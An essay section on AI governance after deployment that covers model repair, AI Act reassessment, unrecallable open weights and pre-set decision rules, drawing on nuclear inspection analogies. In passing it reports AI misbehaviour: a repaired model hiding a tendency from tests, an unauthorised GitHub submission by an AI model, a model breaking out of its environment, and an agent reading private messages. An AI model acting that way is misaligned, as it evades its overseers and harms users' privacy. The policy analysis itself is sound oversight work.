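Repairing a model by training it on instances of bad behaviour can also make later instances harder to identify, which the Code gives as an example of the safeguard limitations developers should report. The model may learn to avoid the examples without losing the tendency behind them. More encouragingly, OpenAI found that better results on tests based on incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. A developer can check whether the tendency remains by keeping some incidents out of the repair and using them only for testing.

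The Code's rule on deliberate changes also covers repairs, so the developer may have to do a full reassessment before releasing the repaired model. The developer need not repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check required before sale, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count. An emergency repair is unlikely to be in such a plan, so it will need a new assessment if it affects compliance. Gradual learning within the plan will not need one, even if the effects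 add up, so the plan should limit how far the system may change.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Withdrawal and recall both depend on the developer controlling the model. Once the developer has published the weights, people can keep copies forever and remove the safeguards. It can still warn users, offer a repaired version and help likely victims protect themselves, but an attacker has no reason to install the repair.

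Monitoring works only if the operator can respond before the flaw reaches its limit, and for published weights a response could take any length of time. If the danger keeps growing, for example because users attach better tools, monitoring will not be enough, so the developer has to show before publication that the risk will remain acceptable for as long as anyone might use the model.

The Code partly accounts for this. It requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the developer distributes the model, including against attempts to remove them by retraining it. It also suggests holding the weights back at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. This is useful, but monitoring a hosted model reveals little about what people will do once they can alter it.

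An unauthorised GitHub submission by OpenAI's long-horizon model showed how quickly a release becomes permanent. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by another company's AI model. The submission was harmless because it contained only a better way to train a small language model, but a dangerous method could have spread the same way.

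Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers study them, and they may find flaws that the developer missed. This benefit may outweigh the loss of control for a small model whose failures do little harm, but the case for publication is much weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Rules fixed before the finding

A company with an idle product has a strong reason to decide that a newly discovered flaw is acceptable. It may raise the limit, reclassify the failures as minor, or find reasons to disregard the test. Any of these decisions can be correct, as FANC's new evidence about the French steel shows. The company can check its reasoning by asking whether it would have accepted the same argument if the argument had made the result look worse.

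The usual protection is to write the decision rules before anyone knows the findings. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digital certificates for AI systems that a regulator could suspend after a serious incident or a change in the model's behaviour. The system would have to pass a set threshold on each of five measures, and every version of the rules would remain on record so that nobody could quietly change them. The proposal is untested, and a public record does not stop a company from openly rewriting its rules, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, but it makes the change visible and forces the company to defend it.

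Fixed rules are weakest when nobody foresaw the kind of finding that turns up. The inspectors at Doel were looking for a different sort of crack, and OpenAI's tests did not cover a model that would spend an hour breaking out of its environment. Similarly, a threshold for wrong payments doesn't help anyone decide what to do about an agent that starts reading customers' private messages. Someone then has to make a new rule when the finding is already known and the product is losing money.

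A certifier can still set the procedure in advance. The certificate could require the operator to suspend or restrict the affected use after any serious finding that the rules do not cover. Before testing, the developer would then write down which tests it will run and which results would allow a restart. Someone without a commercial interest would have to approve both the tests and the restart criteria.

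Under this default, the operator will sometimes stop for an unfamiliar finding that turns out to be harmless. This gives the operator a reason to claim that an unfamiliar finding is really a familiar, minor one, so the outside approver should also decide how findings are classified.

FANC followed much of this procedure in February 2013, when it approved Electrabel's plan and criteria before the restart tests. If they had included a rule for interpreting a bad result from the French steel, the later dispute over whether the sample counted might not have happened.
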